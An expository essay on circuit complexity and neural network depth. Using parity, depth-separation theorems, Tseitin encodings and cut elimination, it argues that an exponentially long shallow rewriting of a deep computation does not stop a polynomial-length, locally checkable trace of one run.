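# Shallow rewriting and step-by-step traces: what stops a deep computation from becoming checkable reasons

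## Two ways to spell out a deep computation

A trained neural network turns an input into a judgment through a long series of arithmetic operations. Nobody writes rules for it. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match the examples, and it produces nothing else. People who are accountable for the judgments of such systems also want reasons that a person, or at least a simple program, could check one at a time. Researchers in AI oversight have long asked whether anyone can extract such reasons from a network.

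Suppose a company trains a network to score contracts for risk, and a lawyer who signs off on the results wants to know why a draft scored 31 out of 100. She could ask for either of two documents. The first would restate the whole evaluator as a list of plain conditions on a contract's wording, valid for every possible contract. The second would record, operation by operation, how the network turned the text of this one draft into the number 31. For some functions, the list is astronomically long while the record of one run is of modest length. People arguing about whether learned judgment can become checkable go wrong when they mistake the length of the list for the length of the record.

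### Circuits, and why a neural network is one

Circuits provide a common way to measure both documents. A circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, each of which takes inputs or earlier results and produces one value. No path loops back, so the values can be computed in order. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions, each using the previous result, so the circuit has size 7 and depth 7. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one is left, also takes seven additions, but the depth is only 3.

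*Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits* (2026) applies the same two measures to transformers, the design behind current language models. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a task with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Size and depth then depend on n, and their rate of growth is what matters. Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of n bounds it. For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Growth is exponential if each additional input multiplies the size or depth by a constant factor, as with $2^n$. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares the gap to the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He concedes that the distinction is crude in extreme cases, since $1.00000001^n$ steps would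 in practice be better than $n^{10000}$, but adds that it has mostly held for real problems.

A neural network on a computer is a circuit in this sense. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) allows gates that combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, and gates that transform a single number. ReLU, for example, transforms a single number by leaving it alone if it is positive and turning it into zero if it is negative. Any implementation of a network already has this form, except that some operations take more than two inputs, and each of these has to be split into a small tree of two-input gates.

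The paper's worked example is a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which adds 2 to the depth. Each unit in the second multiplies four values by weights, sums the products in two rounds and applies ReLU, which adds 4. The output unit does the same without ReLU, which adds 3, so the depth is 9. The three layers have 8, 32 and 7 gates, so the size is 47.

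Real networks are much larger in size than in depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, producing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes a depth of at most 4,490 in the 1-billion-parameter model and at most 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the larger model's parameters are used in at least one multiplication per token, so its circuit has tens of billions of gates.

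### Parity as a formula over the inputs alone

A contract evaluator is too big to write out, but the parity function is small enough. Given n bits, it computes whether the number of 1s is odd. Theorists like it because flipping any one bit of any input flips the answer.

One very shallow way to describe a function of bits is as an AND of ORs, which logicians call conjunctive normal form. Each OR is a clause. It contains some of the input bits, plain or negated, and the formula is true when every clause is true. For two bits, parity comes out as

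$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2),$$

that is, at least one of the bits is 1, and at least one of them is 0. Seen as a circuit, such a formula has depth 2, with a layer of ORs feeding a single AND. It is a shallow re-expression of parity, meaning an equivalent description of the whole function that keeps to a small fixed depth.

The smallest CNF formula that is true exactly when an odd number of its n bits are 1 has $2^{n-1}$ clauses. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) proves this in a few lines. Suppose some clause left out a bit, say $x_5$. Take an input that makes the clause false. The formula is then false too, so the input must have an even number of 1s. Flipping $x_5$ makes that number odd, so the formula should become true. But the clause doesn't mention $x_5$, so it stays false, and so does the formula. Every clause must therefore mention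 every bit, which means it is false on exactly one input. Half of the $2^n$ inputs have an even number of 1s, and each of them needs its own clause.

So each clause rules out one particular string, and the whole formula is a list of all the even strings, which is hardly an improvement on a lookup table.

Any function of bits has a description like this, because one can write a clause for each input on which the function is false. But the description may be too long to use. Aaronson gives the extreme case of a table listing every possible history of a conversation between two people and what one of them would do next in each case. The table is finite but far too large to fit inside the observed universe. The lawyer's complete list of conditions could also be too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits of polynomial size when they measure a network's depth, because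 otherwise a giant table of answers would make any function of n inputs look no deeper than n.

### Parity as a chain of named steps

Nobody who had to find the parity of a row of bits would consult a list of strings. They would go along the row and keep track of "odd so far" or "even so far". The circuit that does this uses XOR gates, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad y_2 = y_1 \oplus x_3,\quad \dots,\quad y_{n-1} = y_{n-2} \oplus x_n.$$

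There are n−1 gates, and the last value is the answer. Each y is a named intermediate result: the circuit computes it once, and later steps refer to it by its label. (Pairing off the bits would use the same n−1 gates at a depth of only about $\log_2 n$. The counts that follow depend on size, and depth does not enter into them.)

One can put the chain into clauses as well. Three bits, the two inputs of a gate and its output, can take eight combinations of values. Four of these are what an XOR gate would produce and four are mistakes. One clause per mistake is enough to pin the gate down:

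| Clause for $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ | The mistake it excludes |
|---|---|
| $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot y_1$ | inputs 0 and 0, output 1 |
| $x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor y_1$ | inputs 0 and 1, output 0 |
| $\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor y_1$ | inputs 1 and 0, output 0 |
| $\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot y_1$ | inputs 1 and 1, output 1 |

The whole chain therefore costs 4(n−1) clauses, plus one clause consisting of $y_{n-1}$ alone, which asserts that the output is 1.

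| Bits | Clauses over the inputs alone | XOR gates | Clauses for the gates | With the output clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 19 | 76 | 77 |
| 64 | 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 | 63 | 252 | 253 |

At four bits, the formula over the inputs alone is shorter than the chain. At six bits the chain is shorter, with 21 clauses against 32, and the gap grows quickly after that. At one clause per second, a reader would need a little over four minutes to read the 64-bit chain and about 292 billion years to read the 64-bit formula over the inputs alone.

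Both formulas are ANDs of ORs, so the difference in size comes from the names. With 64 bits, adding one name, for the parity of the first 32, cuts the number of clauses from $2^{63}$ to $2^{33}$ (about 8.6 billion). Seven names, one for the running parity after each block of eight bits except the last, cut it to 3,584. Emdin and colleagues prove that this trade-off between names and clauses is close to the best possible. They also prove that the parity of n bits needs at least 3n−9 clauses even with unlimited names, so the plain chain is close to the minimum.

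Parity is a function of the x's only, so we need to define what it means for a formula with extra variables to describe it. *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) states the standard definition. A formula encodes a function f if, for every input, f is 1 exactly when some setting of the extra variables makes the formula true. For the parity chain, the only setting that could work gives each extra variable the value its gate takes on that input.

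Those values deserve a document of their own. The clauses describe how the gates behave on any input at all. A trace is the list of every gate's value when a circuit runs on one particular input. A local check is a test that one line of the trace follows from the few lines it depends on. For the input 1011 the trace has three lines beyond the input itself:

| Line | Depends on | Value | Local check |
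|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 0$ | 1 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, correct |
| $y_2$ | $y_1 = 1,\ x_3 = 1$ | 0 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, correct |
| $y_3$ | $y_2 = 0,\ x_4 = 1$ | 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, correct |

The final 1 means "odd", and 1011 does have three 1s.

Suppose that tampering or a machine error changed the second line to $y_2 = 1$. The third line would become 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and the answer would be "even". The check on the third line would still pass, because 0 follows from the two values it depends on. The check on the second line would fail on the clause $\lnot y_1 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor \lnot y_2$. That check uses only $y_1$, $x_3$ and $y_2$, so whoever runs it doesn't need to know how many 1s the input contains. Conversely, if every check passes, the answer is right, because the inputs are given and each line follows from the inputs and earlier lines. A 64-bit input needs 63 such lines.

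### One count quoted as the price of the other

The same gap appears in neural networks. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to rewrite a network as an exactly equivalent decision tree, which can be read as a list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, apply this simple formula." For a tiny network that had learned to approximate y = x², the tree had 16 branches, and only 5 remained after Aytekin removed contradictory and redundant conditions. The boundaries between the five regions were lopsided, which showed that the network had missed the symmetry of the function. But a first layer of 64 units already yields at least $2^{64}$ branches before any pruning, which Aytekin calls intractable. A trace of the network on a single input, by contrast, records only 64 yes-or-no outcomes for those units, along with the multiplications and additions behind each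 one.

Exponential counts of this kind are common in the theory of neural networks. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) reviews theorems on functions that a deep network can represent compactly but a shallow one can represent only at exponential size. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) reports that, for functions whose output cannot change abruptly, the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. These counts are correct, but they apply to accounts of a whole function, to within some permitted error.

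A trace of the contract evaluator's run on one contract has one line per gate, and each line passes or fails its local check separately. Rewriting a deep computation as plain conditions can take exponentially many of them, as parity proves, but it is a mistake to treat that count as the length of a trace. So even though the evaluator's judgment is a deep computation, it doesn't follow that nobody can write it out in steps that anyone could check.

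This mistake is easy to make because an exponential lower bound seems to confirm an older, informal suspicion that some hard reasoning can't be split into small parts. The essay *Intuition* quotes a version of it from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whose example was the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. When Ramanujan was asked how he had solved a difficult problem, he could report only that he had seen the answer must be a continued fraction and had then asked himself which one. Shah remarked that this does not sound very decomposable. The lower bound doesn't prove this, because it applies to shallow formulas that cover every possible input, and Ramanujan was only asked to explain how he solved one problem.

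*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that explicit verbal steps are good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but doubts that they could reproduce the intuitions behind them. One person who replied guesses that working out how and why an opaque computation succeeds could take more than polynomial effort, since it might require new theory. That effort would be needed to understand an algorithm, but not to produce a trace of it.

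The lawyer can have her record of the run. If the evaluator is as large as the bigger Gemma models, the record contains tens of billions of lines of multiplication and addition for every token. She can check each line, but she may well feel that she still doesn't know why the contract scored 31. There are three possible explanations. The first is that a faithful account of a deep judgment is too long for anyone to write out or read. The second is that the steps mean nothing to a person, because no line of the trace has content that a competent lawyer could state and judge in terms of contracts. The third is that she has no specification, a precise statement of what a correct score is, to check the result against.

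## The view that length is the obstacle

Perhaps the lawyer cannot have her reasons because a faithful statement of them would be too long. The argument runs roughly as follows. People can follow an explanation with few layers, where each reason refers to the facts of the case and the conclusion follows from the reasons. Complexity theorists have proved that, for some functions a small deep circuit can compute, every description with few layers is exponentially long. Trained networks compute deep functions, so their judgments have no short explicit form.

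This argument has no named proponent. The papers that prove the theorems are about which networks can represent which functions, and none of them concludes that learned judgment is inexplicable. But the theorems are strong, and they go well beyond the clause count for parity.

### Parity with more than two layers

An AND of ORs has two layers, and one might hope that a third layer, or a tenth, would make parity short. Johan Håstad worked out in 1986 how much the extra layers help. His theorem, which Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, restates and proves in a form that a computer has checked, concerns circuits of AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, plus NOT gates. For every fixed depth d ≥ 2 and all sufficiently large n, such a circuit for the parity of n bits has size at least

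$$\exp\left(\Omega\left(n^{1/(d-1)}\right)\right).$$

The Ω stands for a positive constant factor that may depend on d. The bound holds even if someone designs a separate circuit for each n.

The proof fixes most of the input bits at random and examines what remains. Parity hardly changes: on the bits that are still free, it is again parity or its negation. A shallow circuit changes a great deal, because a single 0 settles an AND and a single 1 settles an OR. Håstad's switching lemma puts a number on this. Take an OR of ANDs in which each AND reads at most w bits, and leave a random fraction σ < 1/5 of the bits free. The chance that the remaining function needs a decision tree more than t tests deep is at most $(10\sigma w)^t$. (A decision tree here is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on single bits.)

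A function with a shallow tree can be written compactly both as an OR of small ANDs and as an AND of small ORs. We can therefore switch the order of the bottom two layers. The upper one then has the same type of gate as the layer above it, so we can merge them and remove a layer. After d−2 rounds, only two layers are left. Every clause of a two-layer formula for parity must contain every free bit, as the flipping argument for CNF formulas showed. These clauses are too narrow for that, so the original circuit cannot have been small.

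Håstad's exponent is the right one. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) gives the matching construction, which computes the parity of n bits at depth c+1 with size $n2^{n^{1/c}}$. For a million bits, that is about $10^{307}$ gates at depth 3, $10^{36}$ at depth 4 and one billion at depth 7. Since a few more layers reduce the gate count this much, it matters what depth someone means by "shallow".

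The lower bound describes how circuit size grows with n and guarantees little at any particular n. With the explicit constants in Wesonga's version, which are not meant to be the best possible, the bound guarantees only a single gate at depth 3 until n reaches about 33 million.

Settling for an approximate description of parity doesn't help much. *Criticality of AC^0 formulae* (2022) reviews the best possible bound, which says that an AND/OR circuit of depth d+1 and size S has correlation at most $\exp(-\Omega(n/(\log S)^d))$ with the parity of n bits. A shallow circuit of size polynomial in n is therefore right on barely more than half of all inputs.

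### Multiplying n numbers with one hidden layer

Neurons in a neural network add up weighted real numbers, which AND and OR gates can't do directly. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) proved a "no-flattening theorem" for such networks. If each neuron in a single hidden layer applies a smooth function σ to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the power series of σ has no zero coefficient up to degree n, then the minimum number of hidden neurons needed to multiply n numbers to any desired accuracy is $2^n$.

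For two numbers the construction is

$$x_1x_2 \approx \frac{\sigma(x_1+x_2)-\sigma(x_1-x_2)-\sigma(-x_1+x_2)+\sigma(-x_1-x_2)}{8\sigma_2},$$

where $\sigma_2$ is the coefficient of the square term in the series. The constants, the linear terms and the squares all cancel, which leaves the product and some terms of higher degree. Scaling the inputs down and the result back up makes those terms as small as one likes. For n numbers the sum has one neuron for each of the $2^n$ ways of putting plus and minus signs in front of the inputs.

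To show that fewer than $2^n$ neurons are not enough, the proof sets up a table with a row for each of the $2^n$ subsets of the inputs and a column for each neuron. Each entry is the product of the neuron's weights on the inputs in that subset. With fewer than $2^n$ columns, at least one row would be a linear combination of the others. Taking derivatives of the network's output would then give a linear relation between different products of the inputs, such as $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$, and no such relation exists.

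A deep network can multiply 32 numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, using four neurons per multiplication. This takes at most 128 neurons (the paper gives 160, apparently by mistake), while a network with one hidden layer needs 4,294,967,296. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) extends this comparison to natural classes of polynomials, for which the number of neurons needed grows linearly with the number of variables in deep networks and exponentially in networks with one hidden layer.

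The $2^n$ requirement applies to computing a product that is right in every detail. A small average error can require far less. If the 32 numbers are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, their product is nearly always tiny, and a network that always outputs 0 has a root-mean-square error of about 0.00000002.

### Folding a line, and measuring a distance

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, compares a deep network with networks of any smaller depth. The building block is the mirror map f, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two small layers of ReLUs compute it:

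$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\big).$$

Feeding the output back in folds the graph again:

| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f applied once | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| f applied twice | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| f applied three times | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

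Each application doubles the number of peaks, from 1 to 2 to 4. After k applications, the graph is a sawtooth with $2^k$ straight pieces, although the network has only 2k layers with at most two neurons each.

The theorem takes $2^k$ evenly spaced points on this line and labels them 0 and 1 alternately. The deep network classifies all of them correctly, but any ReLU network with l layers and at most m neurons per layer, where $m \le 2^{(k-3)/l-1}$, gets at least a sixth of them wrong. Adding two piecewise-linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one into the other can multiply them, so a network with l layers has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces. If that is far fewer than the number of points, many points lie in runs of three or more to which the network gives the same label, and it gets at least a third of each run wrong. With k = 43, the deep network has at most 172 neurons,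 while a two-layer network with 524,288 neurons in each layer still gets at least a sixth of the points wrong.

Only a strange function gives this result. At k = 43, the output swings from 0 to 1 when the input moves by about one part in nine trillion, and nobody would accept a contract score that sensitive. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) adds that the advantage of depth disappears if a network's complexity is measured by a norm that reflects the size of its weights rather than by its number of neurons. When each tooth is less than half as high, repeated folding shrinks the function and creates no new oscillations.

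Eldan and Shamir use a tamer function in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015). It depends, approximately, only on a point's distance from the origin in d-dimensional space. They assume that the neurons' activation function can approximate any reasonable function of one variable and grows no faster than a polynomial, which covers ReLUs and nearly everything else in use. Then, for some constant c > 0 and every large enough d, there are a function g, with values between −2 and 2, and a probability distribution over inputs such that a three-layer network of width proportional to $d^{19/4}$ computes g, but every two-layer network (one hidden layer and a linear output) of width at most $ce^{cd}$ has a mean squared error of at least c, however large its weights.

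Three layers suffice because the first can square the coordinates and the second can apply a function to the sum of the squares. With a single hidden layer, each neuron's output varies along only one direction. A Fourier transform therefore splits the network's output into waves that run only along the neurons' directions. Weighting by the input distribution thickens each direction into a tube, and far from the origin each tube covers only about an $e^{-d}$ fraction of a sphere. The waves that make up g are spread evenly over the sphere, so covering them takes exponentially many tubes.

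### What is known about deeper networks

The contract evaluator has dozens of layers, and an explanation could well have four or five, so a theorem comparing two layers with three does not apply. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, explained why results for larger depths had been hard to get. They used threshold circuits, in which each gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cut-off.

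Suppose someone proved that, for some k of at least 4, polynomial-size ReLU networks of some fixed depth greater than k can compute a function that networks of depth k can compute only at more than polynomial size. Under mild conditions on the function and the inputs, threshold circuits of some larger fixed depth would have the same advantage over those of depth k−2. For k = 5, this would solve a problem that has been open for decades. For k ≥ 6, the proof would also face a barrier that Razborov and Rudich found in 1997. Most known techniques for such proofs could succeed only if pseudorandom functions did not exist, and most theorists believe that they do.

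*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) avoids the conditions. For every k ≥ 2, there is a function that a network of depth k+1 and width about $d^4$ computes exactly, while any network of depth k with width at most $2^d/(2d(k-1))$ has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. The construction places $2^d$ small copies of a function that is hard for depth k−1 so that no flat surface cuts more than d of them. Each neuron in the first layer bends the output along only one flat surface. A narrow first layer therefore misses most of the copies, and on those copies the other layers must compute the hard function alone.

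However, the inputs lie at an exponentially large distance from the origin, and rescaling them to an ordinary range makes the function exponentially steep. Safran describes the case without exponential scales as a major open problem, and also cites a result by Hsu and colleagues: if the inputs are spread uniformly over a cube and the function's steepness is bounded, a two-layer network of polynomial width is enough for any fixed level of average accuracy.

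For a well-behaved function on ordinary inputs, no known theorem proves that a forty-layer evaluator has no short four-layer equivalent. There may well be none, and the lack of a proof doesn't show that one exists.

### A leaf for every pattern

The functions so far were all purpose-built, but any ReLU network, including a trained one, can be converted into a decision tree. Aytekin's tree for y = x² was an example, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an exactly equivalent tree always exists.

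Once we know which ReLUs are off (outputting zero) on a given input, the remaining multiplications and additions reduce to a single linear formula. A decision tree built from the network therefore tests the hidden neurons one at a time, and each leaf holds the formula for one pattern of on and off. With N hidden neurons there are up to $2^N$ leaves. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) work through a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons, which allows 32 patterns. Their algorithm is faster than earlier ones, but they expect it to have difficulty with larger networks, such as those for images.

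The actual number of leaves can be far below the worst case. The sawtooth with three folds uses nine ReLUs, so it could have 512 leaves, but only eight patterns occur for inputs between 0 and 1. Eight is still $2^3$, and the count doubles with every further fold. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) does the conversion in the other direction and shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. Some networks are therefore exponentially more compact than the corresponding trees.

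Building a tree from the data instead of from the neurons doesn't always produce a short one either. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) shows that even when examples of different classes are a constant distance apart, some datasets require a tree of size exponential in the number of features to do even slightly better than chance. The bound improves if a flat boundary separates the classes with a margin.

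Another option is to give up exactness. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) trains a tree to imitate a network, even though the tree may perform slightly worse. Anyone who signs off on the network's decisions would then have reasons for the tree's decisions, which are similar but not always the same.

### From hard functions to learned judgment

The argument that length is the obstacle also requires learned judgments to resemble the hard functions. Lin and colleagues give the best reason to think they do, which is that the data people care about usually come from processes with many steps. In their toy example, the choice between a cat and a dog determines an animal's colouring and posture, these determine an image, and the image is then scaled, shifted and set against a background. They prove that an ideal inference from the data back to the cause can undo the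 steps one at a time, with each stage using only the result of the previous one. A network that comes close to this ideal would compute a long composition of functions, and flattening a composition often makes it much larger.

Shallow rewritings are not always long, however. For example, a single matrix can replace a whole chain of matrix multiplications without any hidden neurons. Lin and colleagues also cite experiments by Ba and Caruana on image classification in which deeper networks were not always better. A network can also compute something simpler than its size allows, as the pruning of Aytekin's tree showed. Showing that a particular evaluator has no short shallow description would require proving a lower bound for the function it learned, rather than for parity.

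The nearest published claim about explanation is in Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. One such question is whether changing at most k features of an input would change the verdict. Answering it takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-complete for a ReLU network, which means no polynomial-time method works in all cases unless P = NP. A finer analysis shows that some of these questions are harder for deeper networks than for shallow ones.

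This is close to the claim that depth makes judgments hard to explain, but length is not the reason. The answer to the lawyer's version of the question might be only four words long, "delete the indemnity clause", and the difficulty is in finding it. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one.

### The choice of gates

Every bound in this section depends on which operations count as a single step. A footnote in Eldan and Shamir makes the point with parity itself. Let a threshold gate be a step. For each i from 1 to n, one gate outputs 1 if at least i of the bits are 1. Add up the outputs with alternating signs:

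$$\text{parity}(x) = T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4 + \cdots \pm T_n.$$

For the input 1011, which has three 1s, the first three gates output 1 and the fourth outputs 0, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means "odd". A 64-bit input takes 64 gates and one sum. This computation has only two layers and no extra variables except the gates' outputs, but it replaces a formula that would take billions of years to read.

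The other hard functions become short in the same way once one adds a suitable kind of step:

| Function | Permitted description | Cost | Step that makes it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | AND of ORs | $2^{n-1}$ clauses | counting the 1s |
| Product of n numbers | one hidden layer of smooth neurons | $2^n$ neurons | multiplying two numbers |
| Sawtooth with $2^k$ pieces | l layers of ReLUs | more than $2^{(k-3)/l-1}$ neurons in some layer | repeating an operation k times |
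| Function of distance in d dimensions | one hidden layer | more than $ce^{cd}$ neurons | computing a distance |

People use all of these steps in explanations. A lawyer who writes "at least three of the five usual protections are missing" has used a threshold gate, and she would not list each combination of missing protections. We therefore can't infer much from a lower bound for AND and OR gates about how long her explanation would have to be.

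Even with richer gates, a function can still lack a short description. One example is the inner product of two bit strings modulo 2, which is the parity of their bitwise product. As Eldan and Shamir recount, Hajnal and colleagues proved that two layers of threshold gates with polynomially bounded weights cannot compute this function at polynomial size, although a small three-layer circuit can. Probably any fixed set of gates, with a fixed number of layers, leaves some useful functions with no short description. Whether the contract evaluator computes one of them is unknown, and the answer could depend on which gates and how many layers the lawyer will accept.

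## The reply that any computation unrolls into a short list of checks

The lawyer can get steps she can check even if nobody knows how long the shortest four-layer description of the evaluator is, because the record of the evaluator's run on her draft grows only in proportion to the number of gates. The construction behind this reply dates from the 1960s and works for every circuit.

### A few clauses for every gate

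In 1966 the Russian logician Grigori Tseitin presented a way to turn any circuit into an AND of ORs whose length is proportional to the circuit's size. The clauses for the parity chain follow his method. In general, we start with a circuit of s gates, each with at most two inputs, and list the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on. We then label each gate's output with a new variable.

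As in the parity chain, one clause per possible mistake is enough, so a gate needs at most four. Some gates need fewer. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g, three are enough:

$$(\lnot g \lor a) \land (\lnot g \lor b) \land (g \lor \lnot a \lor \lnot b).$$

The two short clauses exclude an output of 1 when either input is 0, and the long clause excludes an output of 0 when both inputs are 1. The whole circuit takes at most 4s clauses with at most three variables each, plus one clause that asserts the output.

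These clauses determine the trace of any circuit, just as they do for parity. For a fixed input, each gate depends only on input bits and earlier gates, so once the earlier values are settled, its clauses allow only the correct value. The trace is therefore the only setting of the new variables that satisfies all the gate clauses. A circuit with s gates needs O(s) local checks, meaning at most a constant times s, regardless of its depth.

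The gates of a neural network combine numbers instead of bits, but this changes the length of the list only by a constant factor. A circuit of several thousand gates can multiply two 32-bit numbers, so one could write each multiplication as several thousand lines of bit operations. It is usually more sensible to keep the multiplication as a single line and check it by redoing it.

### A table for a program with loops

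A program can loop and overwrite its memory, but a circuit can't. The construction named after Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin, who worked independently in the early 1970s, handles this by recording the whole memory at every step. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed set of internal states.

A Turing machine for parity has the states "even" and "odd". Its head moves right along the tape and switches state whenever it reads a 1. On the input 1011, the table looks like this, with the state written in the cell where the head is:

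| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, even | 0 | 1 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 1 | 0, odd | 1 | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, odd | 1 | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, even | blank |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | blank, odd |

Each entry depends only on the entry directly above it and that entry's left and right neighbours. For example, "1, even" at time 3 is correct because at time 2 the head was one cell to the left, in state "odd", reading a 1. In T steps the head can reach at most T+1 cells, so there are about T² entries to check.

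Most of these entries repeat the one above. A log that recorded only the cell the head visited at each step would have just T lines. But to check that the head read the right symbol, someone would have to find the last line that changed that cell, which could be anywhere earlier in the log. Copying the whole tape into every row keeps each check local but squares the length. Either way, a program that runs for a polynomial number of steps has a trace of polynomial length.

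### Checking all at once what someone computed in order

The gate clauses are an AND of ORs, so a circuit with two layers can check a trace. This is consistent with Håstad's theorem that no polynomial-size circuit of AND and OR gates with a fixed depth can compute parity, which is 1 if the input x has an odd number of 1s. The clauses compute a different function, which takes both x and a proposed trace y and is 1 if y is the trace for x and ends in 1.

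Whoever wrote down y has already done the sequential work. Each line comes with the values it depends on, so all the lines can be checked at once. With a 64-bit input, 63 clerks could each check one line of the parity chain at the same time. If they had to compute the chain instead, the last clerk could not start until the other 62 had finished.

A shallow circuit that isn't given the trace could try every possible one. For 64 bits, the extra variables have $2^{63}$ possible settings, and an OR over all of them would compute the parity from x alone, but the circuit would again be exponentially large. A small shallow circuit of AND and OR gates can't compute the trace either, because the last line of the trace is the parity, which such a circuit can't compute.

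### What happens without names

A trace is short because each line can refer to earlier results by their labels. If every expression had to be written using only the original inputs, we would have to replace each label with the expression it stands for. When several gates use the same result, each would need its own copy, so the circuit would become a tree.

Squaring a number x 64 times in a row produces a trace of 64 lines. Without labels for intermediate results, the expressions grow from x·x to (x·x)·(x·x) and so on, until the last one contains $2^{64}$ copies of x, or about 18 billion billion. No expression made of additions and multiplications can use fewer copies, because the result has degree $2^{64}$ and an expression with L copies of x has degree at most L. This limit holds because the degree of a sum is at most the larger of the two degrees, and the degree of a product is their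 sum.

The damage from expanding a circuit depends on how its gates are arranged. In terms of AND, OR and NOT, the parity of y and x is

$$(y \land \lnot x) \lor (\lnot y \land x),$$

which mentions y twice. If we expand the 64-bit parity chain, we get $3 \cdot 2^{63} - 2$ mentions of input bits. If we expand the circuit that pairs off the bits, which is only six XOR gates deep, we get 4,096. Neural networks are deep, and they reuse nearly everything. In a plain network with 32 layers of 4,096 units, where each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, the tree for a single output would have about $4 \times 10^{115}$ branches.

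Lemmas are the named intermediate results of mathematics. In formal logic, the cut rule permits them. If A follows from what we know, and B follows from A, the rule lets us conclude B. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that, in a standard system of logic, every proof has a version that doesn't use this rule. Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, describe how much longer that version can become. One of their examples is the pigeonhole principle, that n+1 balls can't go into n boxes without two of them sharing a box. In propositional logic, it has proofs of polynomial size with cuts, but every proof without cuts has exponential size. Carbone describes the typical proof without cuts as an assembly of many copies of the same subproof, just as an expanded circuit contains many copies of the same gate.

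Carbone and Semmes also present a proof by Robert Solovay in which lemmas save far more than this. Call 0 feasible, along with any number we get by adding 1 to a feasible number or by adding or multiplying two feasible numbers. Suppose we want to prove that a tower of 2s, such as $2^{2^{2}}$, is feasible. A multiplication can at most square the largest number so far, so a direct derivation for a tower of six 2s takes about 65,536 multiplications. For seven 2s, the number of multiplications has 19,729 digits.

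Solovay's proof uses a series of named properties. $F_0$ means "feasible". A number x has the property $F_i$ if, whenever a number z has $F_{i-1}$, so does $z^x$. It is easy to prove that 2 has all of these properties. If a tower of 2s has $F_i$, then 2 raised to the power of that tower has $F_{i-1}$, because 2 has $F_{i-1}$. Each such step adds one more 2 to the tower, and after i steps we have a tower with $F_0$. The number of lines in the proof grows only in proportion to the height of the tower. The labels also keep each line short, since writing $F_i$ out in full would take $2^i - 1$ quantifiers.

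*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) proves that removing cuts from a proof in first-order logic, which has quantifiers such as "for every", can lengthen the proof by a tower of exponentials. The tower's height is, up to a constant, the maximum depth of the formulas in the original proof.

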